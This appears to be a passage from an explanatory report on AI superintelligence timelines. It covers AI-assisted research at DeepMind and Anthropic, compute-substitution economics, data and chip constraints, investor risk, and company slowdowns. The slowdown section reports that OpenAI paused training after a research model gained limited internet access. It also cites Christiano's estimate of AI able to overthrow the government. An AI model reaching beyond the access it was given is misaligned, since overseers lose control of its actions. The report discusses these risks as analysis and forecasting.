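Google DeepMind has reported a much smaller effect. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company said in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

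A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements can both be true, because as ideas get harder to find, a company might need a good deal of help from AI just to maintain its old pace. It's also possible that AI's contribution grew during the autumn, or that Kavukcuoglu's assessment of it was more generous than the report's.

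Tadepalli sees DeepMind's recent success as evidence against a large speed-up from AI. Six months earlier, DeepMind's public models were far behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and he had assumed that better internal models would keep those two companies ahead. Then DeepMind's new Gemini models caught up on many benchmarks. If AI were making Anthropic's researchers ten times as fast, a rival with no reported speed-up should have fallen further behind.

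DeepMind's recovery shows that a company can still compete without a large reported speed-up from AI. It is weaker evidence about what happens inside Anthropic, because followers can copy methods that leaders have already proved, and Google has a lot of computing power. Tadepalli also concedes that DeepMind's unreleased models are probably still behind.

For now, AI mostly helps researchers rather than replacing them. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and found it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration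 over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks considered.

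## What could delay superintelligence beyond 2030?

A company could hand all of its AI research over to AI in 2027 and still not have superintelligence by 2035. The AI might be brilliant at AI research but mediocre in other fields, such as medicine, or a shortage of chips might leave it idle most of the time. Governments might also order the company to stop.

### From AI research to everything else

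AI improves fastest when it can try something and quickly find out whether it worked. In AI research, an agent can change a training program, run it and often get a score the same day. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, says feedback may be slower, noisier or more expensive in fields such as biology. By 2030 agents could test millions of changes to training programs, but nobody will know by then whether a school reform introduced in 2028 raises pupils' adult earnings.

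METR's report on Anthropic doesn't address the step from SAR to TED-AI. Tadepalli finds it plausible that tasks without clear measures of success will hold AI back at this step, though he says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) separate "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into better AI, so AI research could accelerate without everything else accelerating. Suppose software efficiency rises tenfold in one year and a hundredfold in the next. If each tenfold gain adds ten points of broad ability in the first year but only five in the second, broad ability rises by ten points in both years, and a doctor or lawyer would see no acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration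 is more likely than a broad one in the near term.

Patel (2026) concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, he says, but it can't be his video editor. He argues, however, that learning methods are general. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also worked for images. They developed reasoning models on high-school mathematics and simple programming, and those models are now useful in many other fields. GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, and Patel expects automated research to produce that much progress in a single year.

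Patel also thinks that researchers can measure general ability directly, for example by how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't exploit. Patel's examples only partly answer this objection, because a diplomatic negotiation has no built-in score as a video game does.

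A lack of data could also delay superintelligence. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) The data improved mainly through filtering text and generating synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields, so an SAR could presumably do it too. But filtering can't recover knowledge that nobody wrote down, which probably includes much of what a good surgeon or negotiator knows.

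General learning methods are a good reason to expect AI that excels at research to improve at most other office work too. They are a weaker reason to expect it to match the best experts in *virtually every* field within a year or two, because scarce data in just a few fields could delay TED-AI.

### More researchers, the same chips

A second possible obstacle is a shortage of computing power for experiments. Once a company chooses and runs every experiment well, another thousand AI researchers can do little except argue about what to try next. How soon that happens depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists often use this formula:

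rate of progress = (½ × *L*^*ρ* + ½ × *C*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *L* is research labour, *C* is experiment compute and *ρ* measures how easily one replaces the other. As *ρ* approaches 0, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights. If *ρ* is negative, compute limits how fast progress can get, however much labour is added. The table shows how many times faster progress becomes when labour grows and compute stays the same.

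| Research labour | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = −0.2 | *ρ* = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 32 | 5.7 |

The columns are close together at ten times the labour, so we can't tell from the speed-up at Anthropic so far which is right. They differ enormously at the levels of labour that an intelligence explosion would involve.

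Epoch AI argued in 2025 that *ρ* might be about −0.4, a figure from American manufacturing. At that value, an explosion driven by software alone would end before efficiency had risen tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note by Davidson, replies to this argument. Davidson doubts that manufacturing is a good guide, because the estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. He also finds it implausible that limited compute would hold progress below ten times today's pace, because unlimited brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and learn more from small ones.

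Davidson's best reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a company can train a model of a given ability with half the compute, it can run twice as many experiments on such models. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and better algorithms don't reduce the compute used at that scale. But Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If a shortage of these experiments severely limited progress, algorithms should have improved more slowly over that period, and they didn't.

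Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how readily compute and researchers can replace each other. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries between 2014 and 2024, so they looked at how far the companies shifted from people to chips. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when each input can readily replace the other and 0 when neither can replace the other at all. When they counted raw compute, the estimate was 2.58, which allows an intelligence explosion. When they instead counted the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, it was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and all but rules out an explosion.

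The study has only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu guessed the figures for research compute by assuming it was always a third of training compute. A constant error in that fraction would cancel out, but a change in the true fraction over the decade could badly distort the second estimate.

Ho and Whitfill have since argued that the debate rests on less reliable data than most people realise and that it needs experiments, such as a company giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

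Neither side has good evidence yet. In 2025, Davidson himself estimated a 10–40% chance that effective compute would grow 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. Even a low ceiling would allow progress several times faster than today's, at least for a while.

### How strong is the loop, and how fast can it turn?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating without extra chips or people if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's best public model gained 16 points between February 2025 and the time of their calculation, so meeting that threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain in productivity. In an April survey, the company's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive, or about 9% per point. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it measures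 how fast people work, not total research output. But the 9% is an average over the whole period, so the recent rate could be higher, and Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold.

AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. If two processes each use half of the compute in a training run and AI makes one of them need almost none, the run still needs about half as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress is fast until the parts that AI hasn't improved make up most of the remaining work.

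The time each round of improvement takes could also limit progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that capability can head towards infinity by a fixed date, as it does in some simple models, only if the time per round shrinks towards zero. Large training runs can take three months or more. If every round took three months, there would be twelve between the start of 2028 and the end of 2030. If capability doubled each round, it would still grow about 4,000 times, so a three-month minimum would rule out the most extreme curves but not superintelligence by 2030. Companies can also shorten the rounds by improving the same model repeatedly after pretraining.

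### Chips, power and money

If software can't sustain the acceleration alone, much depends on how quickly companies can add computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year. If the world now spends $500 billion a year on AI computing, and a dollar buys 40% more computing each year, keeping up that growth for four years would require annual spending to rise to about $15 trillion, roughly half of US annual output. Unless AI greatly enlarges the economy first, computing capacity will have to grow more slowly.

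AI progress could slow sooner if investors lose confidence, because AI companies fund most of their research with investors' money, not revenue. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that the market fell so far that President Trump intervened to reinstate Jensen Huang as head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. In late November the Bank of England warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

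Data centres also need land, electricity and local permission. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition ended at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. According to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in November.

None of this has stopped the construction of data centres so far. Most of those now being built will open over the next year or two whatever happens to share prices, so a financing squeeze that began now would probably have its largest effect on computing power towards the end of the decade.

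That makes the years before 2030 unusually important. Suppose superintelligence requires some unknown amount of computing power, and each tenfold increase has a 22% chance of being enough. If computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes just under two years, so the chance of reaching superintelligence is about 12% a year. If spending then stops growing and only the 40% annual improvement in chips remains, a tenfold increase takes nearly seven years and the yearly chance drops below 4%.

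Someone who expects fast growth from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030 and slow growth after that should give superintelligence a 40% chance by 2030. But their median date would be about 2035, with a 10% chance of arrival after 2080. If they expected fast growth throughout, their median would be 2032, with a 10% chance of arrival after 2044. A forecaster can therefore take both 2029 and 2070 seriously without contradiction. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for an automated coder had a similar shape, with a 10% chance by mid-2027, a median in mid-2032 and a 10% chance after 2085, according to the AI Futures Project. He has since moved his dates earlier.

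The example leaves out better software. If AI kept finding large improvements that work on existing chips, the yearly chance might not fall.

### Abilities that AI still lacks

In that December update, Kokotajlo was unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current AI, because researchers had spent ten years overcoming one supposed limit after another. But he thought two of the claims were especially plausible.

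The first obstacle that could cause a delay is the lack of *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. In ordinary use, a language model's parameters don't change. It can save notes and read them later, but it doesn't get better at a job over several months as a new employee does. Patel has argued for a year and a half that this makes AI less productive than its test scores suggest. An editor who works with him learns from every correction, whereas a model has to work from whatever instructions and notes fit into its input.

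The second is *data efficiency*, the ability to learn from few examples. People pick up new video games very quickly, and Patel calls this one of the main differences between people and current AI. AI's weakness here will matter more if training data runs short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. AI can generate its own practice problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but in other fields it may have to learn from existing examples.

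Recent models also fail at some of the work that matters most to this timeline. GPT-6 could not complete some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. These tasks have definite answers, so a lack of clear feedback can't fully explain these failures.

It is hard to say how long these weaknesses will last, because an SAR might fix them. Cunningham and colleagues describe two possibilities. AI researchers might keep raising benchmark scores without finding the breakthrough that lets a model learn efficiently in a new environment. Or, while trying to raise those scores, they might find a method that learns from few examples and updates the model as it works. Narrow progress would then turn into broad progress very quickly, and missing abilities would give little reason to expect a long delay once AI research is automated.

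### Deliberate slowdown

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is so small because research continues during the delay, and the training run can use whatever researchers discover in that time.

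Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next one, which would lengthen every round of the feedback loop. Lifland estimates that if the company kept to this throughout the acceleration, the SAR would arrive about two weeks later and TED-AI about four weeks later. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the SAR by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement.

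OpenAI has stopped work more completely, but briefly. In August, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), as Axios reported. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

None of these measures would move a forecast of 2028 past 2030, but a ban or an agreement that lasted for years could. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks China would probably have to agree. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a deal. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian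 states might then build advanced AI first.

In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano takes a position between the two. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. Without a slowdown, he sees a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence partway through an intelligence explosion, and American companies would then have to keep racing even if their own models were clearly going wrong.

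People also disagree about whether AI development would restart after a long pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong contributor wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would destroy investors' enthusiasm and leave only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk of stopping for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about something so valuable. Both could be partly right, since investment might take years to recover, and a pause could then last much longer than its supporters intended without being permanent.

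### The Erdil–Kokotajlo debate

Several of these disagreements came up on 27 November, when Patel hosted Kokotajlo and Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind. The two agreed on much more than Patel had expected, according to his *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI makes perhaps ten years' progress in six months by using a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data much more efficiently. Erdil said the evidence wasn't good enough to consider this likely within three years. Kokotajlo considers it more likely than not. He expects AI to take over AI research soon, most likely in 2027, and thinks progress will then probably accelerate a great deal. He also expects weaknesses such as poor data efficiency to "melt away relatively quickly" after that, leaving AI that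 can learn from all sorts of experience.

In the 2025 interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and his Mechanize co-founder Tamay Besiroglu expected AGI in 2045 or later and didn't think an intelligence explosion was plausible. Erdil now takes the possibility of an explosion seriously enough to agree with Kokotajlo that society needs a realistic plan for it, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary. But he thinks it is too early to pause AI development.

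For 2027, Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence, while Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. If Erdil's predictions come true and superintelligence doesn't arrive, AI will have overcome some of its best-known weaknesses without the intelligence explosion that Kokotajlo expects to remove them.
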